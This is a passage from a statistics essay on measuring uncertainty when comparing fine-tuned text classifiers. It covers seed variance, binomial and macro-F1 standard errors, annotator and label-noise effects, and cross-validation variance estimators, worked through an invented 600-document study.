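where *c* is the share of texts on which two runs disagree. For the 409 items of MRPC this gives 0.93 points, compared with the 0.89 that Bui and colleagues measured. For RTE in GLUE, with 277 items, it gives 1.3 compared with 1.5. On small test sets, most of the seed variance among successful runs may therefore be luck over which borderline texts each run gets right. On QNLI, with 5,464 items, the formula gives 0.2 points and the measured value is 0.4, so some runs there were probably better than others.

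The disagreement was 7% on MRPC and 20% on WiC, a harder task that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. If the invented study has two classes and a disagreement in this range, the seeds alone would give each model's accuracy on the 600 documents a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.3 points. The difference between the models would have a standard deviation of 1.1 to 1.8 points, compared with Model A's lead of 2.0 points.

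Leads of this size often shrink with more seeds. With one seed, Islam's method beat a standard form of LoRA by 1.1 points on a small Llama model. Over three seeds the lead was 0.3 points, because the baseline's first run had been its worst. A difference in stability can disappear too. On another model, the new method seemed much less reproducible over three seeds, with a variance 71 times as large as the baseline's. The ratio fell to 1.9 with four seeds per method and to 1.2 with six.

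Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, saw an apparent effect of training size vanish. Their task was to pick the one true statement out of three about an image. They fine-tuned a model with seven billion weights on four training sets, first with seed 42 and later with three fresh seeds, and measured errors on 1,000 test items:

| Training items | Error with seed 42 | Mean error with three fresh seeds |
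|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| 2,348 | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| 2,600 | 3.5% | 4.1% |
| 3,000 | 4.0% | 4.1% |

With seed 42, more data seemed to help up to 2,600 items, but the trend disappeared with new seeds. The step from 2,000 to 2,348 items had looked statistically reliable because the 95% interval for the reduction in errors ran from 0.1 to 2.0 points. Hoque and Hossain calculated that interval by resampling the test items, so it accounted for variation in the test set but not in the seed. Three seeds per size can't exclude a small benefit from more data, but they do show that the original curve was mostly due to chance.

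### Is the seed a setting to tune?

Researchers disagree about what to do with this variation. Reimers and Gurevych (2017) proposed retraining each model with many seeds and testing whether the two distributions of scores differ. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, calls this risky and argues that the seed is a setting like the learning rate, which researchers should tune.

Bethard's argument against varying only the seed depends on the purpose of the comparison. If researchers want to compare the best model each architecture can produce, varying the seed fills the comparison with models nobody would choose. If they want to compare whole families of models, they should vary all the settings, because changing only the seed gives a narrow and biased sample of each family. Bethard also objects to using one fixed seed throughout, because it doesn't guarantee that others can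 replicate the result and may understate what a model can do.

To see how common these practices are, Bethard searched the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics for articles that mention both "random seed" and "neural network", and sorted 85 of them by their main use of seeds:

| Use of seeds | Bethard's verdict | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | safe | 12 |
| Building an ensemble | safe | 13 |
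| Measuring sensitivity to the seed | safe | 12 |
| One fixed seed | risky | 24 |
| Comparing models over seeds only | risky | 24 |

That makes 48 risky articles out of 85. The search covered only articles that mention a seed, so single-seed studies are probably more common than in the table. But half of the risky articles were classed as risky because they compared models over several seeds, and whether that is a mistake depends on which of the three questions from the first section the comparison was meant to answer.

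Bethard is right about the company that ships one blood-cell classifier. The company can train with ten seeds, keep the model that does best on validation data, and test that model on fresh cells, because the nine discarded models don't matter to its customers.

A paper that recommends a pretrained model to other researchers needs a procedure's average performance, which is partly an average over seeds. Reimers and Gurevych's method estimates this part for one training set and one group of settings. Bethard's point about narrow slices is a fair warning against applying the result to an architecture under all settings, but it doesn't count against a claim about a procedure with stated settings. A bigger limitation, which Bethard does not raise, is that the method never varies the training texts.

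Estimating the probability that one procedure beats the other also requires new seeds for both. Comparing the best run of each estimates how often the best of several runs would win, which is useful only to readers who will also train several times and keep the best run. For those readers, choosing a seed is part of the learning procedure, so an evaluation should repeat the choice inside every training set, as with any other tuning, and use new seeds each time.

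Tuning the seed like a learning rate makes sense only if a good seed stays good. Yuan and Zobel object that users can't count on this where they have no labelled data to check it. Dodge and colleagues found that one set of initial weights ranked first on RTE and CoLA, second on MRPC and third on SST. They reported significant differences between the best and worst seeds on every task, for both initial weights and data order. But they picked those seeds after seeing the scores, and only two of the eight differences would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of possible pairs of seeds.

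The consistent success of one set of weights is harder to attribute to chance. Zhang and colleagues list this study among those that used the uncorrected optimiser, so the good weights may simply have been ones that avoided failed training runs. If so, they would matter less today. A seed for the data order is even less useful, because it produces a different sequence of texts on every dataset. Rerunning a good seed may not even reproduce the same model unless the researcher switches on deterministic operations, so saving the model's weights is a safer way to keep it.

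Bethard's warning about a single fixed seed applies to all three questions. If the researcher in the invented study uses seed 42 for every run, a model's new layer will typically start from the same weights in all five folds, so an unlucky start will affect all five scores. Using a different recorded seed for each fold requires no extra runs and lets good and bad starts partly cancel out.

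## Variation from the choice of texts and labels

New seeds leave the 600 documents and their labels unchanged. A different sample of documents would also change the scores, because the models would be trained and tested on other texts. Different annotators would change them too, by labeling some documents differently. If every training run succeeds, the random choice of test documents usually has the largest effect in a study of this size. The annotators' effect is the hardest to detect.

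### Which texts the model labels

Suppose a fitted model would label a share *p* of all texts of its kind correctly. Count each test text as 1 if the model labels it correctly and 0 if not. The mean of one such result is *p*. Its squared distance from the mean is (1 − *p*)² with probability *p*, and *p*² with probability 1 − *p*, so its variance is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

For *n* independent texts the variances add up, and the number of correct labels has variance *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the number by *n* to get the accuracy divides the variance by *n*². The standard error of accuracy, which the first section used without deriving it, is therefore

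$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At Model A's accuracy of 81%, the standard error is 3.6 points for a fold of 120 documents and 1.6 points for all 600. Both figures would be larger if documents shared authors or sources. Because Model B labels the same documents, an easy sample raises both scores, so the difference between them is less uncertain than it would be if each model were tested on a separate sample.

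The binomial formula covers only the variation from the choice of test texts. In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) measured the total error in cross-validated accuracy. He ran simulations in which he cross-validated a simple two-class classifier and compared the result with its accuracy on 10,000 new cases. He combined these results with data from brain imaging studies to give rough bounds that contain about 90% of the errors. The last row of the table below gives the corresponding 90% range from the binomial formula at 75% accuracy, the level he simulated.

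| Sample size | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varoquaux's bounds, in points | ±15 | ±10 | ±6 | ±3 |
| Binomial formula alone | ±13 | ±7 | ±4 | ±2 |

His bounds are wider partly because the score also depends on which cases the classifier learned from. For 600 documents, they suggest about ±4 points, while the formula gives ±2.6 for Model A. A pretrained language model may depend less on the texts it is fine-tuned on than his classifiers did on their training cases, so ±4 is only a rough guide.

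Varoquaux also collected 642 published brain imaging studies, whose median sample size was 89. The larger studies generally reported lower accuracy. Larger samples tend to be more varied, which could make the task harder, but one would also expect this pattern if researchers mostly publish their luckier results.

### Why rare classes make macro F1 noisier

Accuracy averages over all 600 documents, but the F1 of a rare class depends on only a few of them. Suppose 30 of the documents are positive and 570 negative, and a model finds 21 of the positives and wrongly labels 9 negatives as positive. Its precision, recall and F1 for the positive class are all 0.70. F1 for the negative class is 0.98, so macro F1 is 0.84, while accuracy is 97%.

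With *T* for the number of positives found and *F* for the number of false alarms, F1 for the positive class is

$$F_1 = \frac{2T}{T + F + 30}$$

Near the values in this example, one more positive found raises F1 by 2.17 points, and one more false alarm lowers it by 1.17 points. In new samples of the same size and class balance, *T* would have a standard deviation of √(30 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 2.51 and *F* one of about 2.98. The standard error of F1 is then approximately

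$$\sqrt{(2.17 \times 2.51)^2 + (1.17 \times 2.98)^2} \approx 6.5 \text{ points}$$

The same calculation gives a standard error of 3.4 points for macro F1, about five times the 0.7 points for accuracy. Correctly classifying two more positives would raise macro F1 by over two points. Each fold has only six positives, so each one changes the fold's recall by 17 points.

### Which texts the model learns from

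Bouthillier and colleagues compared the effects of the data and the seed on five tasks, two of which used BERT to classify text. For each source of variation, they trained 200 times, changing only that source. To vary the data, they drew a training set at random with replacement and tested on examples they had not drawn. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance as redrawing the data. Changing the order of the data caused about as much variance as changing the initial weights, and repeating the hyperparameter search also caused about as much on average.

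Redrawing the data changes the training and test examples together. On the three classification tasks, Bouthillier and colleagues observed about as much variation as the binomial formula predicts, so most of it probably came from the limited number of test examples and not from differences in what the models had learned.

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, varied the training texts separately. They fine-tuned the smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa on seven text classification datasets. Each run had 1,000 labelled texts, 200 of them for validation, and 1,000 test texts. To isolate one source of randomness, such as the order of the texts, they proceeded as follows:

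1. Hold all other sources fixed and train ten times, changing only the order. Note the mean and standard deviation of the ten macro F1 scores.
2. Repeat this with 100 different settings of the other sources.
3. Average the 100 standard deviations. The result, *c*, is the contribution of the order.
4. Take the standard deviation of the 100 means. The result, *m*, is the contribution of everything else.
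5. Train 1,000 times with all sources varying, and take the standard deviation *g* of the scores.
6. Calculate the importance of the order as (*c* − *m*) / *g*.

A positive value means that the source changes the score more than all the others do together. These are the averages for fine-tuning:

| What varies | Importance |
|---|---|
| Division into training, validation and test texts | 0.52 |
| Choice of the 1,000 labelled texts | 0.34 |
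| Order of the training texts | 0.25 with two classes, −0.14 with more |
| Initial weights | 0.19 with two classes; with more, −0.30 for BERT and 0.04 for RoBERTa |

Choosing different texts to label changes the training texts but not the test set, so its score of 0.34 shows that the training texts have an effect by themselves. Redividing the dataset also changes the test texts, which may explain its higher score.

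These values are not shares of the total variance. With two classes, all four sources score above zero on average, but four separate effects can't each exceed the other three combined, so the effects must overlap. Summers and Dinneen's experiments suggest why, since any change, however small, can alter the course of training. New training texts therefore cause some of the same variation as a new seed would. Both studies still found that the data matter more than the seed, at least on average.

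The averaging in steps 2 and 3 matters because the effect of one source depends on the state of the others. Some earlier studies changed one source while the rest varied freely, and others fixed the rest at a single arbitrary setting. Pecher and colleagues showed how both designs mislead, using models prompted with worked examples instead of fine-tuned. For Flan-T5, the standard deviation of scores on film reviews was 2.2 points when all the sources varied, but 3.0 points when only the order of the examples varied and the rest stayed at one fixed setting. Order therefore seemed to matter more than all the sources together. Averaged over many settings, order contributed only 0.9 points.

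With another model, Zephyr, the researchers let the other sources vary, and every source appeared about equally important because each measurement included the effects of all the others. This confusion helps to explain why earlier papers disagreed about whether prompted models are sensitive to the order of their examples. The same problem arises in fine-tuning when a researcher tries several seeds on one split. The resulting spread measures the effect of the seed on that split, and the effect may be larger or smaller on another.

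### When the seed matters more than the test texts

In a recent experiment, by contrast, scores varied more with the training seed than with the sampling of test questions. For *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 36 billion weights to reason in Greek, using LoRA and about 59,000 examples. Three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They put the sampling error at ±3.4 points and conclude that training variation was roughly twice as large. If ±3.4 is the usual 95% margin, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the standard deviation across seeds is about 2.5 times that.

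Nearly all of this variation came from one partly failed run, which scored 68.7. In that run, the model left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two, and its score on logic questions fell by about 20 points. With only three runs, the 95% interval that Kirouane and Petrocheilos give for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

The binomial formula helps to reconcile these results. Let *q* be the probability, over seeds, that a model labels a particular text correctly. The average of *q* over all texts is *p*, and

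$$p(1-p) = \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)] + \mathrm{Var}(q)$$

The first term on the right comes from borderline texts, which some runs get right and others get wrong, and the second comes from differences in difficulty between texts. If all runs are equally good and their errors on different texts are independent, the seed contributes only the first term, so the variance it adds can't exceed the binomial variance. The first term equals half the share of texts on which two runs disagree. Bui and colleagues measured disagreement of 7% to 20% on two tasks, which would make the first term 23% to 65% of the binomial variance at 81% accuracy.

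The seed can matter more than the test texts only if some runs are really better than others. Suppose the true accuracy of the runs has a standard deviation of τ. This adds τ² to the variance of a single run's score, and a larger test set doesn't reduce it. The two effects are equal when

$$n = \frac{p(1-p)}{\tau^2}$$

At 81% accuracy, the test texts and the seed contribute equal variance with about 1,500 test texts if τ, the standard deviation across seeds, is 1 point, 385 if it is 2 points, and 80 if it is 4.4 points. The test texts therefore tend to add more variance than the seed when the test set is small and training is stable, while the seed adds more when the test set is large or some runs fail. The failed run imagined for Model A in the previous section lowered its score by 5.5 points, more than three times the standard error from the test texts.

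### How the labels limit the score

A model can't score 100% if some of the labels it has to match are wrong. Suppose there are two classes, the annotators mislabel a random share *e* of the texts, and a model's true accuracy is *a*. The model gets credit when it and the label are both right, and also when both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + a(1-2e)$$

A perfect model scores 1 − *e*, and the gap between any two models shrinks by the factor 1 − 2*e*. If 10% of the labels in the invented study are wrong, a perfect model would score 90%. Model A's 81% would correspond to a true accuracy of 88.8%, and Model B's 79% to 86.3%.

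The limit matters most for very accurate models. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) rechecked a benchmark in which a model chooses the dictionary meaning of a word in context. They changed 211 labels and removed 56 items that had no valid answer. The best models now score about 95%, and the top three model families are too close to separate. On the hard items, three lexicographers reached a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.537, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

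Independent mistakes by annotators lower the score, but they vary from text to text like any other error, so the binomial formula already allows for the noise they cause. It does not allow for an annotator's consistent habits, such as counting mild criticism as negative when another annotator would not, because these affect every fold in the same way. Drawing new folds or resampling the documents does not measure this effect either, since both reuse the same person's judgements. The study has 600 documents, but their labels may reflect the habits of only one or two annotators.

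*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found in simulations based on real annotations that tests gave p-values that were much too low when they ignored how each annotator behaved across items. This made differences between models look more certain than they were.

A few changed labels can change the result of a comparison. With two classes, changing the label of a document on which the models disagree lowers one model's score by a point and raises the other's by a point, so the gap between them shifts by two. Model A leads by 12 documents, so six changed labels, 1% of the dataset, could erase its lead.

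### Do other annotators produce another ranking?

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested this on 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two experts had judged which answer in each pair was better. Where the members of each group agreed among themselves, the two groups' labels still differed on 23.6% of pairs, and on 9.2% they chose opposite winners. Yet the six models ranked in the same order under either group's labels, because most of the disagreements cancelled out.

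The models' win rates did change, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Jha estimates that two models less than about 4.3 points apart have at least a 5% chance of swapping ranks when the annotators change. By the same calculation, a two-point lead would reverse about 22% of the time. These figures are for win rates, not classification accuracies, so they may not apply to a study like the invented one.

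Jha also estimates the chance that at least one model changes rank as 28% for six models and 86% for ten. The 28% assumes evenly spaced models and is probably too low for the actual ranking, in which two models are only 0.8 points apart. Jha estimates that those two alone have a 38% chance of swapping. Resampling the pairs also gave 28%, but that procedure kept the same annotators. Still, rankings with many close models are clearly more likely to change.

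*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected faulty items in another benchmark, which tests systems that turn questions into database queries. After the corrections, the 16 systems' ranks changed by five places on average, and one system rose from 14th to 5th.

In text classification, new labels can also widen the gap between two models. Chalkidis, Brandl and Aslanidis (2025), in *Identifying Fine-grained Forms of Populism in Political Discourse*, fine-tuned models on sentences labelled by four students from Donald Trump's 2016 speeches. The expert who had trained the students then relabelled the test speeches. On the students' labels, RoBERTa had a macro F1 of 0.746 and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.740. On the expert's labels, they scored 0.800 and 0.768, so RoBERTa's lead grew from 0.6 to 3.2 points without retraining.

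Much of that change came from the rarest class, positive references to "the people", which makes up 3.4% of the sentences. The test set probably contains only about a hundred such sentences, so the new gap is uncertain too. The students' labels scored 0.737 against the expert's, lower than the RoBERTa model trained on the students' labels. Annotators' errors can partly cancel out in training, so a model may be more accurate than the labels it learned from.

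### Errors in the training labels

Label errors also affect what a model learns, and some models tolerate them better than others. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) flipped a random share of the training labels on a sentiment task with two classes. These are the resulting accuracies:

| Labels flipped | None | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3% | 90.7% | 88.8% | 75.5% |
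| Qwen2 | 94.4% | 90.7% | 81.6% | 57.7% |
| Llama-2 | 94.1% | 91.6% | 95.1% | 85.1% |

Qwen2 led GPT-2 by three points with the original labels but trailed it by seven when 30% of them were flipped. Llama-2 did better with 30% of its labels flipped than with none, which is more likely to reflect run-to-run variation than a benefit from the errors. Real annotators make most of their mistakes on ambiguous texts, and those mistakes may do more or less damage than random flips. Correcting real training labels can help. When Philippov and colleagues used leading language models to relabel a standard training corpus, three older systems improved by several F1 points on test sets they had not relabelled.

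### Checking the labels that decide the comparison

If several people have labelled each text, researchers can measure how much the ranking of systems depends on who the annotators were. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly ranks the systems using random subsets of the annotators and compares the results with the ranking from all of them. Majority votes are unstable in this test because removing one person can reverse a narrow vote. The paper's alternative estimates how often each annotator confuses one grade with another, and gives partial credit when the right label is uncertain. It needs annotators who have labelled many of the same texts, which small studies often lack.

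A researcher with one label per document can test whether the comparison depends on the annotator by having a second annotator relabel only the documents on which the two models disagree, without seeing the predictions. Where the models predict the same class, they are both right or both wrong, so the label can't affect the difference in their accuracy. If A and B disagree on 10% of 600 documents, the second annotator has 60 to label. The researcher can then calculate A's lead separately with each annotator's labels. If the lead changes sign, more training runs won't settle which model is better.

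## Why the spread across folds is not an error bar

The 2.5 in "81.0 ± 2.5" for Model A is the standard deviation across folds, which, as Baygin and colleagues warn, is not automatically an uncertainty interval. It does not imply that the model's true accuracy lies between 78.5% and 83.5%, or that a repeat of the study would give a mean within 2.5 points of 81.0, though a reader will probably draw one of these conclusions.

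Fold scores differ because each fold contains different test documents, each model is trained on a partly different set, and each run may use its own seed. The small size of the test folds usually matters most, since the choice of 120 test documents alone gives a standard deviation of 3.6 points. Model A's standard deviation is lower, at 2.5 points, but an estimate from five values is imprecise. If the scores are roughly normal, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 1.5 to 7.3 points.

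The standard deviation across folds also depends on the number of folds. With ten folds of 60 documents, the test documents alone would produce a standard deviation of 5.1 points, compared with 2.3 for two folds of 300. The mean over all 600 documents is about equally precise in each case. Moving from five folds to ten therefore tends to increase the reported ± value, although the estimate is no worse.

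### What dividing by √5 leaves out

The mean of *K* independent measurements has a standard error equal to their standard deviation divided by √*K*. For Model A this gives 2.5/√5 = 1.1 points. But the fold scores are not independent, because any two training sets in five-fold cross-validation share 360 of their 480 documents. Each document that tests one fitted model also helps to train the other four. If the 600 documents include some unusually instructive examples, most of the fitted models learn from them and their scores rise together.

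Let σ² be the variance of one split's score over imagined repetitions of the whole study, and τ the covariance between the scores of two splits. The variance of the sum of *K* scores consists of *K* variances and *K*(*K* − 1) covariances. Dividing by *K*² gives the variance of the mean:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\tau$$

The covariance τ measures the chance error that all splits share because they come from the same 600 documents. As the number of splits grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the total approaches τ, which Eve and colleagues describe as an irreducible component due to the finite dataset. If every run uses the same seed, a good or bad set of starting weights can add to this shared error.

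The spread of the scores can't reveal τ. A lucky sample that raises all five scores by two points leaves the differences between them unchanged. The sample variance *S*² of the scores has an expected value of σ² − τ, so the usual formula *S*²/*K* is too small by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\tau - \frac{\sigma^2 - \tau}{K} = \tau$$

The usual formula therefore omits exactly the shared part.

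### Nadeau and Bengio's correction

To correct the formula, a researcher needs a value for τ. Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed to assume that the correlation between two split scores, τ/σ², equals the share of the data in the test set. With *n*_test and *n*_train for the sizes of the two sets, substituting this into the formulas above gives

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\text{mean}) = S^2\left(\frac{1}{K} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)$$

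For five folds, the factor in brackets is 1/5 + 120/480 = 0.45, compared with 0.2 in the usual formula. This makes the standard error √(0.45/0.2) = 1.5 times as large, so Model A's rises from 1.1 to 1.7 points.

The correction matters more when a researcher repeats the cross-validation. Suppose ten repetitions give 50 split scores whose standard deviation is still 2.5 points. Dividing by √50 gives a standard error of 0.4 points, and a hundred repetitions would reduce it to 0.1, even though the researcher has labelled no new documents. The corrected standard error is 1.3 points in both cases.

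The assumed correlation has a simple rationale for random splits. Suppose the choice of training texts had no effect, so that every fitted model made the same predictions. Two random test sets of 120 documents from the same 600 would share 24 on average, so their scores would have a correlation of 24/120 = 0.2, which is the test share. In k-fold cross-validation, however, the test folds share no documents, so under the same supposition the correlation would be zero and the usual formula would be right. The correlation between fold scores comes from training, and the correction allows for that only roughly.

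The allowance can be too large or too small. For random splits, Eve and colleagues found that extra splits often improved precision by much more than the approximation implies. The allowance may be too small for a procedure whose results depend heavily on which texts it learns from. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, derive an exact formula for the variance, but a researcher would have to estimate its terms, which depend on the model and the population.

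Another weakness of the correction is that it multiplies *S*, the standard deviation across folds, which is hard to estimate from only five folds. Model B's *S* of 1.9 points gives a corrected standard error of 1.3 points. The binomial formula for 600 documents at 79% accuracy gives 1.7 points, even though it covers only the variance from the choice of test documents. When the corrected figure is smaller than the binomial one, as here, the fold spread is probably low by chance, and the researcher should use the binomial figure.

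### Why one cross-validation can't measure its own error

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula for estimating this variance from one k-fold cross-validation is unbiased for every distribution of data. An estimator is unbiased if its average over imagined repetitions of the study equals the true value.

The reason lies in how the single results depend on one another. Count each document as 1 if the model labels it correctly and 0 if not, and let μ be the expected result. Only three quantities determine the variance of the mean:

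- *a*₁, the variance of a single result;
- *a*₂, the covariance of two results in the same fold, which come from the same fitted model;
- *a*₃, the covariance of two results in different folds, whose models share most of their training documents.

For 600 documents in five folds,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean}) = \frac{1}{600}\,a_1 + \frac{119}{600}\,a_2 + \frac{480}{600}\,a_3$$

To estimate these quantities, a researcher can average the squares of single results and the products of pairs of results. A squared result has expected value *a*₁ + μ², a product of two results from the same fold has *a*₂ + μ², and a product of two results from different folds has *a*₃ + μ². This gives three averages for four unknowns. The weights in the formula add up to 1, so combining the averages with these weights gives the variance plus μ², and the data provide no separate estimate of μ² to subtract. A researcher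 therefore cannot tell from one cross-validation whether five high scores come from a good procedure or from a sample that happened to suit it.

Even very small covariances noticeably increase the standard error because so many pairs contribute. At 81% accuracy, *a*₁ is 0.154, which alone gives a standard error of 1.6 points. If *a*₃ were only 0.0002, a correlation of about 0.001, the standard error would rise to 2.0 points.

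Researchers have since tried three ways around the theorem. They have used biased estimators, which can still be useful, made assumptions about the learning procedure to supply the missing information, and run more than one cross-validation. The resulting intervals do not all estimate the same quantity.

### Which accuracy the interval is about

An interval around 81.0% could be meant to contain any of three accuracies. The first is the average true accuracy of the five models fitted during cross-validation. The second is the true accuracy of the sixth model, trained on all 600 documents. The third is the average accuracy of the learning procedure over training sets and seeds.

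The failed run imagined earlier, which lowers Model A's mean to 75.5%, shows how much these quantities can differ. An interval of a few points around 75.5% may contain the average accuracy of the five fitted models, one of which is useless. The sixth model will probably score several points higher. The procedure's average accuracy depends on how often runs fail, and five runs are too few to establish that.

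In *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020) estimate the average test error of the models fitted across the folds. They prove that, under certain conditions, the cross-validated mean is approximately normal around this average in large samples. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the results on individual texts divided by √*n*, where *n* is the number of texts. For accuracy, this is essentially the binomial formula, which gives Model A a 95% interval of 81.0 ± 3.1 points.

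The target of these intervals changes between studies because new documents, folds or seeds would produce different fitted models. Bayle and colleagues state that, for learning procedures with random elements, their results hold conditional on that randomness, so the interval leaves out variation due to the seed. O'Connell and Speiser cite a later result by Lei that gives a stability condition under which the average of the fitted models and the average of the procedure coincide, but a procedure whose runs often fail is unlikely to meet that condition.

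Some intervals need no large-sample approximation, but they are too wide to use. In one regression experiment, the narrowest of these that Bayle and colleagues tried was 91 times as wide as the widest of their own intervals.

### Is fine-tuning stable enough?

The main condition in Bayle and colleagues' proof is loss stability. Suppose a researcher replaces one training text with another, trains again with the same seed, and compares the two fitted models on new texts. Let *h* be the first model's error on a new text (1 if wrong, 0 if right) minus its average error over all new texts, and let *h*⁽ⁱ⁾ be the same quantity after replacing training text *i*. The loss stability is

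$$\gamma = \text{average over } i \text{ of } \mathbb{E}\big[(h - h^{(i)})^2\big]$$

As the dataset grows, γ has to shrink faster than Var(*q*)/*n*, where *q* is the chance that the procedure labels a particular text correctly and Var(*q*) measures how much texts differ in difficulty. Because the average error is subtracted, changes in which texts a procedure gets wrong count against it, but a general rise or fall in accuracy does not.

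At Model A's accuracy, Var(*q*) is at most 0.154. With 600 documents, γ would have to be well below 0.154/600, or about 0.00026, so replacing one training text would have to change the model's result on far fewer than one new text in 4,000.

Fine-tuning probably does not come close to meeting the threshold. On the two tasks discussed earlier, Bui and colleagues' runs with different seeds gave different predictions for 7% and 20% of the test items. Summers and Dinneen found that the smallest possible change to one weight caused nearly as much variation as a new seed, and a different text in an early batch changes far more than one weight. Pretrained networks were much more stable in Kwok and colleagues' experiments, so replacing a text may have less effect than changing the seed. But even a 7% difference would have to fall by a factor of about 270 to meet the threshold.

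Bayle and colleagues cite proofs that many procedures are stable enough, including stochastic gradient descent, the family that includes the usual optimisers. Those proofs concern how fast instability shrinks as datasets grow, and instability that shrinks fast can still be large at 480 training documents.

A weaker condition is enough when the number of folds stays fixed. Each fitted model's pattern of errors must approach the average pattern over training sets, so that the variance of its departures from that average, divided by Var(*q*), tends to zero. If models trained on different texts disagree as much as Bui and colleagues' runs did, this ratio is between 0.3 and 1.9 at 81% accuracy. The ratio could fall with more data, but it is not near zero in a study of this size.

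These conditions guarantee the interval, but it can be accurate without them. Once a fold's model has been trained, the fold's test documents are independent, so the binomial formula correctly describes how the fold's score varies around that model's true accuracy. Only dependence between folds can make the combined interval inaccurate. If training is stable, ±3.1 points is therefore a reasonable but not guaranteed interval for the average true accuracy of the five fitted models.

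A researcher can check stability with little compute by replacing one training document, keeping the seed, switching on deterministic operations and training again. If several of the 120 test predictions change, the researcher can't rely on the theorem.

### An interval from cross-validating many times

Bates and colleagues show that cross-validation intervals can be too narrow when the dataset is small and the procedure depends heavily on it. They simulated 90 cases with 1,000 features, only four of them informative, and fitted a logistic regression that keeps only some of the features. They then calculated 90% intervals from the individual results, using the same formula that gives Model A's 1.6 points. The intervals missed the fitted model's true error 31% of the time, instead of the intended 10%. The estimated variance was too small by a factor of 2.65, so the intervals needed to be about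 1.6 times as wide.

The same formula does well in one paper and badly in the other. Bayle and colleagues use it for the average performance of the fitted models and assume stability, while Bates and colleagues use it for the performance of the model trained on all the data, where stability is doubtful. The latter also say it is unclear how the large-sample theory relates to samples as small as theirs. If Model A's procedure behaved like their example, its standard error would be 2.6 points instead of 1.6.

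Their remedy is to observe the error of cross-validation directly on parts of the dataset. They call it nested cross-validation, but it has nothing to do with tuning. With five folds, it works as follows:

1. Set one fold aside and cross-validate the procedure on the other four. Note the mean score.
2. Train one model on all four folds and score it on the fold set aside.
3. Square the difference between the two scores.
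4. Subtract the sampling variance of the score from step 2, which the single results in that fold provide.
5. Repeat this for every fold and for many partitions, and average the results.

The subtraction works because the fold set aside was not used in the first four folds' cross-validation, so its score differs from the model's true accuracy only because of the choice of test documents. The expected squared difference in step 3 is therefore the squared error of the cross-validated mean plus the variance from sampling test documents, and subtracting that variance leaves the squared error. The average estimates the mean squared error of a cross-validation, and its square root replaces the standard error.

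The inner cross-validation trains on only three folds, or 360 documents, so the result needs rescaling to the full dataset. *Confidence intervals for the Cox model test error from cross-validation* (2022), which applies the method to survival models, describes separate adjustments for the error and for the bias of the mean.

In many of Bates and colleagues' experiments, the resulting intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. They built the intervals for the model trained on all the data because the subtraction works for that target, and they do not know how to do the same for the procedure's average. For linear regression, an interval for the fitted model is wider than one for the average, so using it for the average is cautious.

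The method requires too many training runs for most fine-tuning studies. Each partition has five folds, and each fold takes four inner runs and one outer run, for a total of 25 runs per model. A hundred partitions would take 2,500 runs, or almost nine days at five minutes per run. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) addresses this problem for regression, but shortcuts of that kind do not work for transformers.

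### How often the usual intervals are right

Roth measured coverage on up to 1,850 of the real tabular datasets from the selection experiments. For each dataset, Roth withheld half the rows, ran five-fold cross-validation on the other half, and checked whether the 95% interval for AUC contained the value measured on the withheld half. Intervals calculated with the fold standard deviation divided by √5 and the usual multiplier of 1.96 contained that value only 55% of the time. Using 2.78, the multiplier from the t distribution for five values, raised coverage to 70%.

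Correlated folds account for only part of this shortfall. A multiplier of 1.96 is too small for five values, so coverage would be only 88% even if the scores were independent and normal. The AUC on the withheld half is also a noisy estimate of the true AUC. That half has as many rows as the half used for cross-validation, so its AUC has roughly as much sampling error as the cross-validated mean would have with independent folds. This lowers the expected coverage to 76%. Correlated folds and other causes, such as the smaller training sets in cross-validation, account for the remaining drop from 76% to 55%.

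The noise in the withheld half may also help explain why coverage hardly changed with dataset size, staying at 56% or 57% from under 200 rows to over 5,000. This noise and the interval both shrink as the dataset grows, so the shortfall the noise causes would be the same at every size. Roth instead takes the steady coverage as a sign of a structural fault in the variance estimate.

Roth then compared six ways of constructing the interval on 1,761 datasets, with three repetitions of five-fold cross-validation. The second column shows how far each interval extends on either side of the mean, in fold standard deviations, if it uses five fold scores:

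| Interval | Half-width | Coverage, logistic regression | Coverage, decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by √5, multiplier 1.96 | 0.88 | 61.4% | 57.2% |
| Divided by √5, multiplier 2.78 | 1.24 | 74.6% | 71.5% |
| Nadeau and Bengio's correction | 1.31 with multiplier 1.96 | 75.9% | 75.5% |
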